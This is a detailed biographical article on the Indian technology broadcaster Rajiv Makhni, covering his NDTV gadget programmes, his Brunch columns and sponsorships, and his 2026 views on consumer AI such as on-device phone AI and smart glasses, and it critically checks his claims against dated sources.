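# Rajiv Makhni: technology broadcaster, columnist and commentator on consumer AI

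## Technology television at NDTV, to 2023

Rajiv Makhni is an Indian technology journalist and television presenter. He spent about two decades at the news broadcaster New Delhi Television (NDTV), where he reviewed phones, laptops and other electronics on the weekly programme Gadget Guru and on Cell Guru, a programme about mobile phones. He also wrote a technology column for the Hindustan Times group. He left NDTV in May 2023 and has worked independently since. In *Rajiv Makhni*, Bhandari (2024) reported that he calls himself an "un-influencer" because he mostly tells people what not to buy. His comments on artificial intelligence (AI) come out of this work and mostly concern consumer products such as phones, wearables and assistants.

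Much of the public account of Makhni's career comes from his own interviews and from biographies that speaker agencies write to win bookings. This account conflicts in several places with records that carry dates.

### Early career

Makhni attended The Doon School, an Indian boarding school, and earned an MBA at the Monterrey Institute of Technology and Higher Education, according to the speaker agency Engage4more's page *Rajiv Makhni*. He started out in the food business. Outlook Luxe's magazine interview *‘Tech Guru’ Rajiv Makhni On Foldables, AI Smartphones & Aspirational Gadgets* (2026) says he founded Slice of Italy in 1995. Third Eyesight, a retail consultancy, describes it as a Delhi pizza chain with 250,000 customers and says it started in 1996.

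He then began writing for magazines and newspapers. In a companion interview, Outlook Luxe's *Inside India's Tech Storytelling Revolution* (2026), Makhni recalled that Indian technology journalism at the time meant specialist magazines such as PC World, whose writers were enthusiasts talking down to everyone else. He wanted to write as someone who had just bought the product and was asking how he would use it, what disappointed him and what excited him. He said most people told him he was "just dumbing technology down". He replied that he was only writing from the user's perspective, which made the subject interesting.

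Makhni named no critic, so only his side of this exchange is on record. His reply is a good one for buyers, who need to know whether a battery lasts the day but don't need to understand its chemistry. It doesn't fully answer the objection, though, because a review can take the buyer's side and still leave out the engineering that would explain why a product disappoints.

### Gadget Guru

Gadget Guru dates from 2005, and its two presenters give different accounts of how it began. Vikram Chandra, later chief executive of the NDTV group, gave his version to Saikia (2015), in *Arnab Goswami persuaded me not to give up hosting 'Gadget Guru'*. Chandra was managing editor of NDTV Profit, then a new business channel, and thought its audience also wanted to hear about gadgets, so he and his colleagues came up with the programme. At first he presented it alone from the roof of a building, with a few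 gadgets and no proper set. Makhni joined "after some time", following a surprise audition.

Makhni places himself at the start of the show. He told Outlook Luxe that "we came up with" it, and that Prannoy Roy of NDTV asked him whether he would have enough material for 30 minutes every week. His account and Chandra's can both be true if Roy asked this when Makhni joined. Chandra was running the channel and gives the more detailed account of who had the idea.

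Roy doubted that there would be enough new products to cover. As Makhni remembers it, in 2005 a new phone came out every six months and a new laptop once a year. Those figures are surely too low for the whole market, but a weekly half-hour programme uses up products quickly. Makhni told Roy not to worry, and he now says that 80 or 90 products appear in a week. The programme also filled time with material that did not depend on launches. The episode list on Prime Video's *Gadget Guru* (2018), which covers 2016 and 2017 in most detail, includes Instagram tips, advice for owners of slow Android phones, a visit to a Timex watch factory and long reports from the trade fairs in Berlin, Las Vegas and Barcelona.

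The reviews centred on a verdict, which Makhni described as telling viewers "buy this, don't buy this", and then saying whom a product was right for and what a buyer should not expect of it. When a product suits some people and not others, this advice is more useful to a shopper than a score. In episodes listed on Prime Video, Makhni and Chandra compared an HP laptop with its competitors, ran a "shootout" of affordable Bluetooth speakers, and compared the old MacBook Pro with its replacement. When the telecoms company Reliance Jio started its 4G service, they went around Delhi and other parts of the country to find out whether it met expectations.

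Other items on the same list have little to do with buying advice. One episode featured a Sennheiser audio product priced at 40 lakh (4 million) rupees, and another featured a drive in a Volvo. In an earlier special, Makhni returned to The Doon School to debate gadgets with the pupils and keep goal against their best strikers. *Gadget Guru Rajiv Makhni goes back to school* (afaqs!, 2008) announced it for 5 September 2008 on the lifestyle channel NDTV Good Times. These descriptions are publicity and don't show how often the presenters advised viewers against buying something.

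When NDTV started its Prime channel in 2014, the electronics retailer Croma sponsored the evening's technology programming, according to afaqs!'s *NDTV launches India's first 2-IN-1 channel*. A retailer that stocks many brands has less reason to care which phone wins a comparison than whether viewers are advised to buy nothing. No evidence has emerged that Croma influenced a verdict, but the sponsorship matters because Makhni's reputation rests on telling people what to avoid.

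AI came up occasionally. In a January 2017 episode, the two presenters discussed how quickly AI and robotics were advancing, and Chandra described two pieces of technology he had seen at Davos.

### Cell Guru and the other programmes

Cell Guru applied the same approach to mobile phones. It was on air by 29 March 2008, when it ran an item on a text-messaging application from the advertising technology company Affle, according to Affle's *SMS2.0 coverage on NDTV 24x7*. In January 2009, NDTV posted a compilation, *Best Of Cellguru 2008*, which also suggests that the programme ran through 2008.

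Gadgets 360's *Cell Guru's Own G8 Phone Summit!* is a typical later episode, from late 2019 judging by its phones. It reviewed two phones with confusingly similar names, the LG G8s ThinQ and the Moto G8 Plus. The LG's selling points were mid-air hand gestures and palm-scan unlocking. The Motorola cost about 14,000 rupees, and the question was whether it could challenge Xiaomi, a leading maker of cheap phones. The episode then compared Xiaomi's Redmi Note 8 Pro with the Realme XT and picked a winner. Other episodes featured celebrities. NDTV's index of Makhni's work, *Rajiv Makhni*, lists an April 2012 episode in which the film actor Katrina Kaif co-hosted and talked about a new BlackBerry.

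exchange4media's *NDTV 24x7 gives viewers a platform to air their views* (2008) announced NewsNet 2.0 in May 2008, with Makhni as host at 10.30 pm on weeknights. It was hardly a technology programme, as it covered whatever people were arguing about online, from illegal film downloads and the legalisation of marijuana to cloned babies and regretted tattoos. Later accounts of Makhni's career list a NewsNet 3.0, without dates. The number suggests that it continued the same programme.

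Walk the Tech Talk interviewed people who buy technology for large companies. The guest in NDTV's *Walk the tech talk with Wipro* (2009), a 24-minute episode posted on 28 February, was Laxman Badiga, chief information officer of the Indian IT company Wipro. He spoke about telepresence, video links good enough to make a distant person seem present in the room. In NDTV's *Walk The Tech Talk with Thomson Reuters* (2009), posted two weeks later, that company's vice-president of IT explained how staff in different places could work together cheaply. NDTV's captions name the guests but not the interviewer. The trade press credits Makhni as the host of the series.

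### Editorial role

Makhni was a senior editor at NDTV, responsible for one subject. The better evidence for this is a 2015 NDTV press note, quoted by Saikia, that calls him "Managing Editor, Technology, NDTV", and the trade report of his departure eight years later, *Rajiv Makhni quits NDTV*, which gives the same title. Speaker agencies describe broader roles and disagree with each other. London Speaker Bureau's *Rajiv Makhni* calls him "the Managing Editor of NDTV", which would put him in charge of the newsroom, while Engage4more lists him as a managing director for over 21 years, which would make him a company executive.

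Besides presenting, Makhni wrote for NDTV's website, including a 2013 article on predictions that the internet was about to collapse. In 2016 he travelled with Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, for three days through Mumbai, Hyderabad and Delhi, and interviewed Cook at the offices of the food-delivery company Zomato. In *NDTV's Rajiv Makhni in conversation with Apple CEO Tim Cook*, Makhni then answered the questions people had been asking him. He said Apple would eventually make iPhones in India, "just not right away", and would open its own shops there, but would not sell subsidised phones through a network operator.

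The article reads very differently from a product review. Apple's publicity staff had offered the trip, and Makhni called it an item ticked off his bucket list. To his credit, his forecasts are definite enough for a reader to check, but the article contains little that Apple would have minded.

NDTV also put Chandra and Makhni "at the helm" of its Tech Conclave, an industry conference. According to NDTV's *Conclave Schedule* for 13 April 2018, Makhni moderated a panel on fitness technology and another on whether smartphones were the biggest threat to security and privacy, with a BlackBerry executive and a Supreme Court advocate among the speakers. Chandra moderated the panel on AI.

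### The printer-ink story

Makhni told Outlook Luxe that a story about printers, which he did not date, changed how he saw his work. Printers were cheap but their ink was expensive, so the purchase price was the wrong figure for shoppers to compare. The programme called printer ink "black gold" and calculated its cost by weight. The team then took a cartridge to Nehru Place, a Delhi market, where traders refilled it for a small fraction of the price of a new one.

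The figures in Makhni's retelling are inconsistent. He recalled a black cartridge that held 50 ml and cost 3,000 rupees or more, and from this he put the price of ink at 4 to 5 lakh rupees a kilogram. But 3,000 rupees for 50 ml is 60,000 rupees a litre, and a litre of water-based ink weighs roughly a kilogram, so his price per kilogram is about seven or eight times what the cartridge figures imply. At 4 to 5 lakh rupees a kilogram, 3,000 rupees would buy only 6 to 7.5 g of ink. Small inkjet cartridges do hold about that much, so perhaps the price per kilogram was right at the time and the 50 ml is the mistake. He also gives two prices for the refill, first about 200 rupees and then 50.

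Even at 200 rupees, the refill still cost only a fifteenth as much as a new cartridge. The comparison is a little unfair to the manufacturers, because a new cartridge includes hardware as well as ink, and on some printers that hardware includes the print head. Makhni also said the quality was "fine", but he described no print test or page count.

Makhni said most of the printer companies complained that he was telling people the whole category was wrong. He answered that he was not, and concluded that the programme should examine categories as well as products. The manufacturers had understood the story, since a viewer who took it seriously might well have put off buying a printer. But Makhni's conclusion is sound, because if every printer on the shelf runs on overpriced ink, a comparison of five printers will still produce a winner, and the buyer will never hear about the largest cost of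 owning it.

The story's effect is unclear. Makhni believes it led many companies to look at the cost of printing, though he named none. By 2016 Gadget Guru was featuring a printer that could produce up to 6,000 pages without a refill, so manufacturers were by then selling products that addressed the problem. Without more evidence, it seems unlikely that an Indian television item pushed them to do so.

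### The "world's first" and ratings claims

Makhni told Outlook Luxe that Gadget Guru was "the world's first television show on gadgets", which he said he learned only afterwards, and that the BBC and CNN followed a year or two later. This is wrong, because at least two British programmes came first. The BBC's technology programme Click, originally Click Online, started on 6 April 2000, and Channel 5's The Gadget Show, which reviewed consumer technology, started on 7 June 2004. Gadget Guru cannot be much older than Chandra's channel, which a pre-launch trade report, *NDTV business channel launching 10 January; Profit likely name*, expected to go on air on 10 or 17 January 2005.

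A notice from BBC World (2001) described Click Online as a weekly programme whose subjects included new products, "gadgets and games", so arguing that Click was really about the internet does little to save the claim. In any case, The Gadget Show is as much a gadget programme as Gadget Guru. The Screen Savers, on American cable television, began even earlier, in May 1998, and mixed computer help with gadget reviews.

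A claim to be first in India would be more plausible. Chandra recalled that there were no good programmes of the kind when he had the idea. Competition arrived at some point. In an undated discussion on a viewers' forum, *does anyone watch this programme*, one member listed Gadget Guru on Friday evenings alongside Tech2.com, a technology programme on two rival channels.

Makhni also claimed that Gadget Guru was number one among lifestyle shows for 16 years by TRP (television rating point, the Indian measure of a programme's audience). He offered no figures, and no published ratings have turned up to support the claim. Saikia's anniversary report contains none, though NDTV had every reason to promote the show there. Chandra told her only that the show was "one of the most successful technology shows". He added that Arnab Goswami, a former colleague who had become editor-in-chief of the news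 channel Times Now, had talked him out of giving it up by saying that everyone watched it. Agency Masala's *Rajiv Makhni Quit NDTV After 20 Years of Stint* calls it one of India's most-watched technology shows, also without giving a number.

It is unclear what figure would support the claim that Gadget Guru was "number one among lifestyle shows". The programme began on a business channel, and by 2015 it aired weekly on three others, NDTV Good Times, NDTV Prime and the English news channel NDTV 24x7, so the claim could refer to one channel's audience or to several combined. A broadcaster does not give a programme three weekly slots after ten years unless it is doing well. The schedule is therefore evidence of lasting success, but it falls far short of showing 16 unbroken years in first place.

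### Departure in 2023

News that Makhni had left NDTV came out on 29 May 2023 in *'Tech guru' Rajiv Makhni quits NDTV after more than 20 years* (Swastik, 2023). Makhni confirmed it and said in a statement carried by Agency Masala that he was "evaluating three offers" and would announce his choice within days. He gave no reason for leaving. Many senior people were leaving at the time, including the journalists Sarah Jacob, Nidhi Razdan and Sreenivasan Jain.

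If Makhni spent "more than 20 years" at NDTV, he joined in 2003 or earlier, before Gadget Guru existed. That is possible if he already worked there when he had the surprise audition, but neither he nor Chandra has said so. Before he left NDTV, he also started an online channel, Tech Makhnified. A producer's CV on Bold.pro describes work on it from 2019 to 2022.

The trade report of Makhni's exit named the YouTuber Gaurav Chaudhary, known as Technical Guruji, as his likely successor, and NDTV announced the signing on 8 June 2023. Chaudhary had more than 35 million followers online. According to afaqs!'s *NDTV & Gadgets 360 signs Gaurav Chaudhary a.k.a Technical Guruji*, he was to present two weekly programmes, Gadgets 360 with Technical Guruji and Tech with TG, from 10 June on NDTV 24x7 and NDTV India. Chaudhary said he wanted to make technology "more simplified for the masses", an aim Makhni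 had once had to defend. In July 2025 NDTV also hired Aayush Ailawadi from the India Today Group as Editor, Tech and AI, according to exchange4media's *Aayush Ailawadi joins NDTV as AI & Tech Editor* (2025).

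## The Hindustan Times columns and the work on stage

While at NDTV, Makhni wrote a technology column for Brunch, the weekly lifestyle magazine of the Hindustan Times. He also hosted a television quiz, and speaker agencies still offer him for corporate events.

### When the column ran

The earliest trace of the column is a page by Creatigies, a marketing agency, about a weekly feature called "Aircel Techilicious" that the mobile operator Aircel sponsored. The page dates the feature to 2011 in its heading and 2010 in its text. The earliest firmly dated instalment is from 8 January 2017, and the latest is from 30 August 2020. Magzter, a digital newsstand that carries Brunch, lists these later columns under individual headlines without a series title, so it is unclear when the column stopped using the Techilicious name.

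The column's end date is less clear. Magzter's *Brunch Magazine* (2024) still advertised Makhni on technology for the issue of 18 May 2024, alongside Vir Sanghvi on food and travel and Sanjoy Narayan on music. But none of the eight stories it listed for that issue was a technology column; they covered subjects such as convent education, ramen, contaminated spices and 25 years of Fashion Week. Magzter's *Brunch Magazine* (2025) repeated the advertisement word for word for the issue of 4 January 2025, so the advertisement is standing text and weak evidence of what any one issue contained.

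In November 2025, another writer covered Makhni's old subject for the magazine. In *Downside to an upgrade*, Fernandes (2025) complained that each new phone felt like the same idea rehashed. This doesn't settle whether Makhni's column had ended either, since a magazine can run a feature on phones and keep its phone columnist. I can't say with confidence, but the evidence suggests that the column had stopped, or become occasional, by the spring of 2024.

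### Three columns from 2017 and 2020

Magzter lets non-subscribers read part of three columns. Two of them appeared within a month of each other, so the three are a poor sample of a column that can be traced over about ten years.

Makhni wrote the first on a night flight to Las Vegas, on his way to the CES trade show. *Most Anticipated Gadgets Of 2017* (2017) lists the products he most looked forward to that year, and its forecasts are specific enough to check.

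His predictions about Apple were his most accurate. Most people expected the next iPhone to be called the iPhone 8, but Makhni went "out on a limb" and predicted the name iPhone 10, for the tenth anniversary. That September Apple announced both an iPhone 8 and an iPhone X, pronounced "ten". He also correctly predicted the glass body, wireless charging, the OLED screen and the removal of the home button. He was wrong about the curved display and "zero bezel", since the iPhone X had a flat screen with a visible border and a notch.

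The other two forecasts were less accurate. He expected Nokia's return to begin with the P1, a waterproof high-end Android phone with a very sharp screen. HMD Global, which had licensed the Nokia name, announced its first Android phone on the date of the column. It was the Nokia 6, a mid-range model without waterproofing. He also described a Google laptop running Andromeda, a new operating system that would combine Android with Chrome OS. Google released a laptop that October, the Pixelbook, but it ran Chrome OS, and Andromeda never came out.

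Four weeks later, *The Most Awaited Phones Of 2017* (2017) asked which new phones would beat the competition and, "more importantly, which one will work for you?" Makhni began with Samsung's Note 8. The company had withdrawn the previous model, the Note 7, a few months earlier because its batteries caught fire, and he wanted to see whether Samsung would now take risks or play safe. He answered mostly with rumours of a much better voice assistant, a camera to rival Nokia's 41-megapixel PureView (he wrote 42), a new way of taking notes, and battery materials that could not catch fire. Samsung's actual remedy was to give the Note 8 a slightly smaller battery than the Note 7 and test its batteries more thoroughly.

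To his credit, Makhni labelled the rumours as rumours, but neither list could offer the kind of advice he gave in his television reviews. On Gadget Guru he told viewers "buy this, don't buy this" about products he had in front of him. In early 2017 buyers could not yet try a Note 8 or an iPhone X, so there was no way to tell which phone "will work for you". In practice, such a list encourages readers to wait, which helped those who wanted the new iPhone but not those who held out for an Andromeda laptop.

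The third column is much closer to the television method. In *Samsung Note 20 Ultra Vs The Rest Of The World* (2020), Makhni argued that Samsung should rename its new phone the "Benchmark 20 Ultra", because reviewers measured all other flagship phones against each new Note. He then set out to make that comparison himself. He granted that the phone was not perfect and had rivals, but called it "a winning combination" of design, screen, performance, camera and S Pen, Samsung's stylus.

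Measuring everything against one phone shows readers what they would gain or lose by choosing another, but it also favours the phone that sets the standard. Few rivals had a stylus, for example, so they are at a disadvantage even for a buyer who would never use one. Cell Guru's comparison of the Redmi Note 8 Pro with the Realme XT avoided this problem because it matched two cheap phones that the same person might be choosing between. The Note 20 Ultra, by contrast, cost about 105,000 rupees in India.

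Some of the praise needed more care. Makhni wrote that, apart from its large camera bump, the phone was "much slimmer than any other". It was 8.1 mm thick, but Samsung's Galaxy S20, released earlier that year, was 7.9 mm. He also admired its "Quad HD+ display with a 120Hz refresh rate". Both figures are correct, but the phone could not use them at the same time. At 120Hz, which makes scrolling look smooth, it dropped to a lower resolution, and a buyer paying extra for the screen would want to know that. The benchmark did not last, because the Note 20 series was the final one Samsung sold under the Note name.

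### Aircel's sponsorship and pressure from advertisers

The only source found for the Aircel deal is Creatigies, which is careless with details, giving two different years and spelling the columnist's name "Rajeev Makhani". The agency was also promoting its own campaign when it called the column one of the magazine's most eagerly awaited features. The sponsorship itself is probably real, since an agency has little reason to invent a client.

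Aircel's sponsorship matters because Aircel was a telecommunications company competing for customers, and Creatigies describes the column's subject as trends in telecommunications and technology. In 2011 Indians across the country gained the right to keep their phone number when they changed operator, and Aircel launched its 3G service and began selling the iPhone 4. A columnist writing about phones at that time could hardly avoid subjects in which the sponsor had money at stake. Croma's later sponsorship of NDTV's technology evenings raised a milder version of the problem.

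If Brunch printed the title as Creatigies gives it, readers saw the sponsor's name every week, which is a fairly prominent form of disclosure. They would not have learned from it whether Aircel could suggest subjects or see the text before publication, or whether any of the money reached Makhni. There is no evidence that Aircel influenced what he wrote. To find out whether it did, one could compare how the column treated Aircel and its competitors during and after the sponsorship.

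Indian reviewers faced pressure from advertisers in those years. In Open's *Confessions of a Gadget Reviewer* (2011), an unnamed journalist with almost eight years at major publications recalled working for a technology magazine when an advertiser threatened to pull out over a bad review. The editors did not give in. The account is a single anecdote and is not about Makhni. The reviewer added that companies can't bully a senior reviewer into praise, which leaves open whether they can bully junior ones.

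Open's reviewer also described pressure from readers, who blame whoever recommended a gadget when it breaks. A reviewer who advises against a purchase faces much less of this risk, because the reader never owns the product or finds out whether the advice was wrong. So telling people what not to buy, the habit on which Makhni has built his reputation, may take more courage in dealing with manufacturers than with the audience.

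The same reviewer pointed out that people in the job don't have to buy a phone, camera or laptop, because they use the ones they review. This is convenient, but it also makes it easier to forget how much it hurts to pay for them. One reader had asked for a 2,000-rupee phone that would do everything.

Besides Brunch, Makhni has written for the Outlook Group, Mansworld, T3, Travel and Leisure International and The Man, according to London Speaker Bureau.

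### Tech Grand Masters

Makhni hosted at least three seasons of Tech Grand Masters, a technology quiz on NDTV Good Times. Schools, colleges and companies competed against one another in the second season, which NDTV made with the production company Big Synergy, according to Adgully's *NDTV Good Times all set to launch tech quiz show*. The questions covered new gadgets, inventions and landmarks in the history of technology.

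The third season began on 30 November 2013, with 30 teams and 32 episodes, and aired at 7.30 pm on Saturdays and Sundays. BestMediaInfo's *NDTV Good Times brings third season of Tech Grand Masters* (2013) listed some of the contests, several of which look lopsided. Modern School faced IIT Kharagpur, one of India's leading engineering institutes. Google played Amity Law School, and The Mother's International, a Delhi school, played the consultancy Accenture.

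A new scoring system rewarded speed as well as knowledge. Teams started at the bottom of a pyramid of hidden tiles and worked their way up through small games, such as word mazes and matching exercises. The golden peak was worth 100 points at the start and lost five each time the host asked a question, so after ten questions it was worth only 50. Rewarding speed perhaps gave a quick school team some chance against adults who worked in the industry.

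Makhni promoted the programme in a very different tone from the one he used for other people's products. He said the second season would rewrite "television game show history" and called the third "three times bigger, better and more entertaining". Such claims are usual for hosts in press releases. Both reports are close to press releases themselves, and neither includes viewing figures or a winner's name.

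London Speaker Bureau calls the quiz "Croma Tech Grandmasters". Neither announcement mentions Croma, so the retailer may have sponsored only the first season or one after the third.

### Speaking and hosting

The speaker agencies give very little detail about Makhni's work at events. London Speaker Bureau tells prospective clients that his biography includes his previous engagements, but the biography names no event, client or date. The bureau lists only "Technology" under popular talks and elsewhere describes his subjects as "a range of business, leadership and industry subjects", which would fit almost any speaker it represents. It also says he gives keynotes in Hindi, while Engage4more lists him as an English speaker.

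Engage4more presents him as a motivational speaker and suggests hiring him for conferences, panel discussions, festivals and sports clinics. It credits him with an award as "Television Anchor Of The Year" but doesn't give the year or the body that awarded it. The agencies offer him for bookings, but their pages don't show how often he is booked. The clearest dated example of his work at an event is NDTV's own technology conclave of April 2018, where he moderated two panels.

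The agencies are also slow to update their pages. In May 2026, three years after Swastik reported his departure from NDTV, London Speaker Bureau's page still called him the network's managing editor and described his programmes there as current.

Engage4more's main selling point is that Makhni, "unlike typical influencers", calls out unnecessary purchases. The agency is selling his independence to companies, and some of the companies that want a technology speaker also make or sell the products he reviews. Neither agency publishes its fees or his clients, so there is no evidence that a company whose products he reviews has hired him. Still, a list of the companies that have paid him to speak would be more useful to his readers and viewers than anything in the biographies.

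## Independent reviewing and views on AI, to 2026

Since leaving NDTV in May 2023, Makhni has worked mainly online. He was already making online videos while at NDTV, so he moved away from television more gradually than his profiles suggest.

### YouTube, Instagram and Amazon

His YouTube channel, Tech Makhnified, was running by 2019. Engage4more describes the channel's videos as unboxings and reviews of the latest technology. He also posts reviews on Instagram. Bhandari credited him with a "multi-million following" on social media but gave no figure for either platform.

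In *The Tech Whisperer*, a profile that Entrepreneur India published on 22 June 2025, Mahanta wrote that Makhni was "leading a tech show on Amazon" but did not name it. Mahanta presents the show as part of a pivot Makhni made when television was losing ground to YouTube and Instagram. It is probably *Tech With Rajiv Makhni* (2021), which has one season on Prime Video. Its page lists only episode 24, an eight-minute video dated 25 September 2021. If this is the right programme, Makhni was making it 20 months before he left NDTV. Prime Video names him as the studio, which suggests that he produced the videos himself and used Amazon to distribute them.

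In the description of episode 24, "5 Essential Gadgets Everyone Should Own", Makhni assumes that everyone needs a phone, a laptop and a TV, and promises five more devices that will make daily life easier. Makhni's six-minute review on the same service, *Acer 65-inch TV* (2023), is subtitled "Best QLED under 90K!" (QLED is a kind of LCD screen that uses tiny particles called quantum dots to improve colour.) In the blurb, Makhni credits Acer with bringing QLED to people who thought it was only for the "super rich", but Xiaomi had been selling a 55-inch QLED TV in India for about 55,000 rupees since December 2020. Makhni ends the blurb by asking whether the Acer is "too good to be true", although the subtitle already calls it the best in its price range.

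### The "un-influencer"

These titles fit poorly with what Makhni told Bhandari in an article dated 1 January 2024. He described himself as an "un-influencer" who points out gimmicks and "just marketing hype". He argued that brands now promote every phone and laptop as the next big thing, and that technology influencers make this worse by unboxing everything and calling it "wow". People who "save a lot, work very hard", he said, then spend the money on a product that disappoints them.

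The argument is strongest for people on tight budgets, who can't easily replace a bad phone, but it combines two different problems. Some products don't do what the advertisement promised, which a reviewer can discover by testing them. Others work well but are hardly better than what the buyer already owns, and that depends on the buyer. Makhni also mentioned credit in May 2026, when he told Outlook Luxe that "No Cost EMI's", interest-free monthly instalments, had helped Indians "become more aspirational than you can afford". He may have been joking, but instalments explain some overspending that hype alone does not.

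Mahanta gives Makhni's slogan as "Be Aware, Not Influenced". The slogan means that viewers should learn enough to decide for themselves. This is a little different from telling them what to avoid, because a reviewer who talks someone out of a purchase also influences them.

A story Makhni tells about a viewer shows that people buy on his word. In about the second half of 2023, a woman of around 70 came up to him at an airport and said, "I absolutely hate you." She had bought a phone because of one of his videos, and it was terrible. Makhni told Bhandari that the brand and model were good but she had got a bad unit. He spoke to the manufacturer, which replaced the phone, and she was very happy with the new one. Seconds after meeting her, he met a seven-year-old follower, and he concluded that people of any age now have strong opinions about technology.

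The story also illustrates a limit of reviewing, since a reviewer who tests one phone learns almost nothing about how often that model fails. If 3% of units were faulty, for example, there would be a 97% chance that the review unit worked. Makhni handled the complaint well, but most buyers can't get a well-known journalist to contact the manufacturer for them. The warranty and the quality of the repair service matter more to these buyers, and a reviewer could usefully cover both.

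The clearest recent example of un-influencing is in the Outlook Luxe interview. Makhni said companies "like boat" had flooded the market with "digital junk", and that it was time to announce the date of their funeral. He was criticising firms that import products from China and put their own label on them. boAt is a large Indian brand of earphones and smartwatches, and few reviewers who hope for advertising would say this about a brand that size.

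### AI in his work before 2026

Makhni's earliest known coverage of AI was his January 2017 discussion with Chandra on Gadget Guru and the voice-assistant rumours in his column soon afterwards.

Makhni's first long discussion of AI on record is *Scared of AI?*, a 58-minute interview with the entrepreneur Raj Shamani on the podcast Figuring Out. It was released on 24 June 2023, less than a month after the news that Makhni had left NDTV. According to the timestamps, they spent 14 minutes on AI in daily life and 12 on whether its future is scary, nearly half the episode in total. The show notes include the question "AI Se Darna Chahiye Kya?" (Hindi for "should we be afraid of AI?"), but not Makhni's answer.

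The notes also link to the chipmaker AMD's page for Ryzen AI, its brand of laptop processors with built-in AI hardware. Tracking labels in the link include "KOLCollaboration" and "Ryzen-Narrative-India". KOL stands for "key opinion leader", a marketing term for an influencer, so AMD very probably paid for the episode or supported it in some other way. The deal may have been with Shamani alone, and the link doesn't show that Makhni received money. Still, the conversation suited AMD's promotion of AI processors because it moved straight from "What Is A Processor?" to AI.

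Apart from that podcast, no statement by Makhni on deepfakes, privacy, jobs, regulation or catastrophic risk has come to light.

The agency Engage4more now markets him as a speaker who makes AI "understandable and actionable for everyone", but does not name any talk he has given on the subject.

### The May 2026 interview

Makhni's fullest published comments on AI are in an interview that Outlook Luxe ran on 21 May 2026. The magazine asked which AI gadgets Indians were choosing. He answered "AI cameras, without question", and added that readers already owned one. He said mid-range phones from Vivo, Oppo and Samsung recognise the scene, correct skin tones for South Asian complexions and brighten low-light photographs. He called this "AI hardware" on a device that costs 20,000 rupees.

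Asked to choose one AI device that symbolised the present, Makhni picked the mid-range Android phone, "the one 400 million Indians actually use". He said it now runs almost all its AI without the cloud, handles 22 Indian languages, processes payments, detects health anomalies and generates images. He said "the most consequential AI deployment in human history" had happened quietly on an 18,000-rupee phone on a college bus while the industry obsessed over "AI pins and smart glasses and robot butlers".

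He also predicted that "everybody will start owning smart glasses" and that people would reach all their AI through a small clip-on, an earphone or a wristband. An AI agent, software that carries out tasks for its user, would get them into a restaurant, book a ticket or make a plan with three friends, and they would no longer have to look at a screen. He expected earphones to compete on real-time translation between Indian languages, which he described as "already here".

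Makhni gave many statistics in the interview without sources, and some are wrong. He said India shipped 134 million smartwatches in 2023, but the market researcher IDC counted about 134 million wearables of every kind that year, including earphones, and only about 53 million were smartwatches. He also said Indians were "buying fewer gadgets" just after saying that sales in the 2024 festive season rose 3% by volume and 9% by value, which would mean they bought more gadgets and paid about 6% more for each. His figure of 400 million users is believable given the 659 million smartphone owners he cited, but it needs a source before anyone repeats it.

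### How much AI runs on the phone

On-device AI runs on the phone's processor, while cloud AI sends the request to a data centre. On-device AI works without a signal, responds quickly and can keep personal data on the phone. Its main constraint is memory, because the phone has to load the AI model, the large set of numbers the software computes with.

Makhni is right about cameras. In a typical night mode, the phone takes a burst of short exposures, lines them up and averages them. Random noise falls with the square root of the number of frames, so averaging nine frames cuts it to a third. A small model can also recognise food, a face or a sunset and adjust the colours. This has to happen within seconds, with or without a signal, so the processing is normally done on the phone.

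The low-light processing isn't as new as Makhni suggested. He said it "would have required a studio five years ago", meaning in 2021, but Google released its Night Sight mode in 2018, and Realme was selling phones with a night mode in India for under 15,000 rupees in 2019. Better skin tones would be a benefit, since phone cameras have a history of lightening dark skin, but he cited no test of them.

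Phones can run only small chatbots. A language model with 3 billion numbers takes up about 1.5 GB of memory when compressed to four bits per number, which is a common level. That fits on a phone with 6 or 8 GB, although Android and the other apps need most of the space. Google built Gemma 3n, released in 2025, for devices like these, and it can run in 2 or 3 GB. A model that size can summarise a message or suggest a reply. The strongest models are far too large for a phone. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has a trillion numbers and would need about 500 GB at the same compression.

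Even Apple, whose phones cost several times as much as Makhni's example, sends harder requests to servers. In March 2025 it postponed a version of its assistant Siri that would draw on a user's emails and app data. In an example from Open's *Intelligence Lag*, Siri would find a friend's weeks-old message about a concert, look up ticket prices and perhaps book the seats. In June 2026 Apple announced an assistant that could use everything on the device to answer questions and complete tasks, according to a newsletter quoted in Oman Observer's *Siri, surveillance and the search for human connection* (2026). Siri could use that data without doing all the computing on the phone, and The Currency's *Our gadgets finally speak human and tech will never be the same* reported that Google would power the new Siri.

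The other items on Makhni's list don't support his claim much. India's instant payment system, UPI, normally needs a connection to the banks, and a payment isn't AI. Handling 22 languages may only mean displaying them, which Indian rules have required phones to do since the late 2010s. Health monitoring usually depends on a watch or band. Popular chatbot apps generate their images in data centres.

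The claim about "almost all AI" might still be true if it refers to the number of separate operations. A phone uses small models every time it takes a photograph, predicts a word or recognises its owner's face, and these operations probably outnumber the questions people ask chatbots. But in 2026 most people who hear "AI" think of chatbots and image generators, and for those the claim is wrong. Buyers can check this by switching a phone to flight mode, which stops the ChatGPT app from answering but still lets the camera take night photographs.

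### The 18,000-rupee phone

Makhni's broader point is that a modest technology used by hundreds of millions of people can matter more than an impressive one used by a few. This applies wherever the computing happens, and cloud AI arguably strengthens it, because a cheap phone can then use a model it could never run itself. Chougule, in *Itel Super Guru 4G Max Feature Phone Launched in India*, described a keypad phone with an AI voice assistant for 2,099 rupees. A phone that cheap is very unlikely to run a capable language model on its own chip.

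"The most consequential AI deployment in human history" is still too strong. Google Search and Facebook's feed have used AI for years to choose what billions of people see, and they have a better claim to that description than a phone camera. AI on cheap phones has also been publicised, as manufacturers have advertised "AI cameras" on inexpensive models in India since about 2018. An un-influencer might be expected to question that label.

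His argument also depends on such phones staying cheap. At about 95.5 rupees to the dollar, the rate the Hindi news site Rashtriya Khabar used in June 2026, a phone priced at 18,000 rupees costs about $190. Running more AI on the phone requires more memory, which raises the cost of making it.

If the price rose by 30%, for example, Makhni's phone would cost about 23,400 rupees, or $245. People who already own one could keep using it, so the students most at risk would be those buying their first phone. They might have to settle for an older or second-hand model with less memory for AI.

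### Smart glasses and the clip-on agent

In one interview, Makhni mocked the industry for obsessing over smart glasses and also predicted that everybody would own a pair. The two statements are consistent if he meant that the industry was early but would turn out to be right. He didn't say so, however, and he included the glasses among products for "the coming days".

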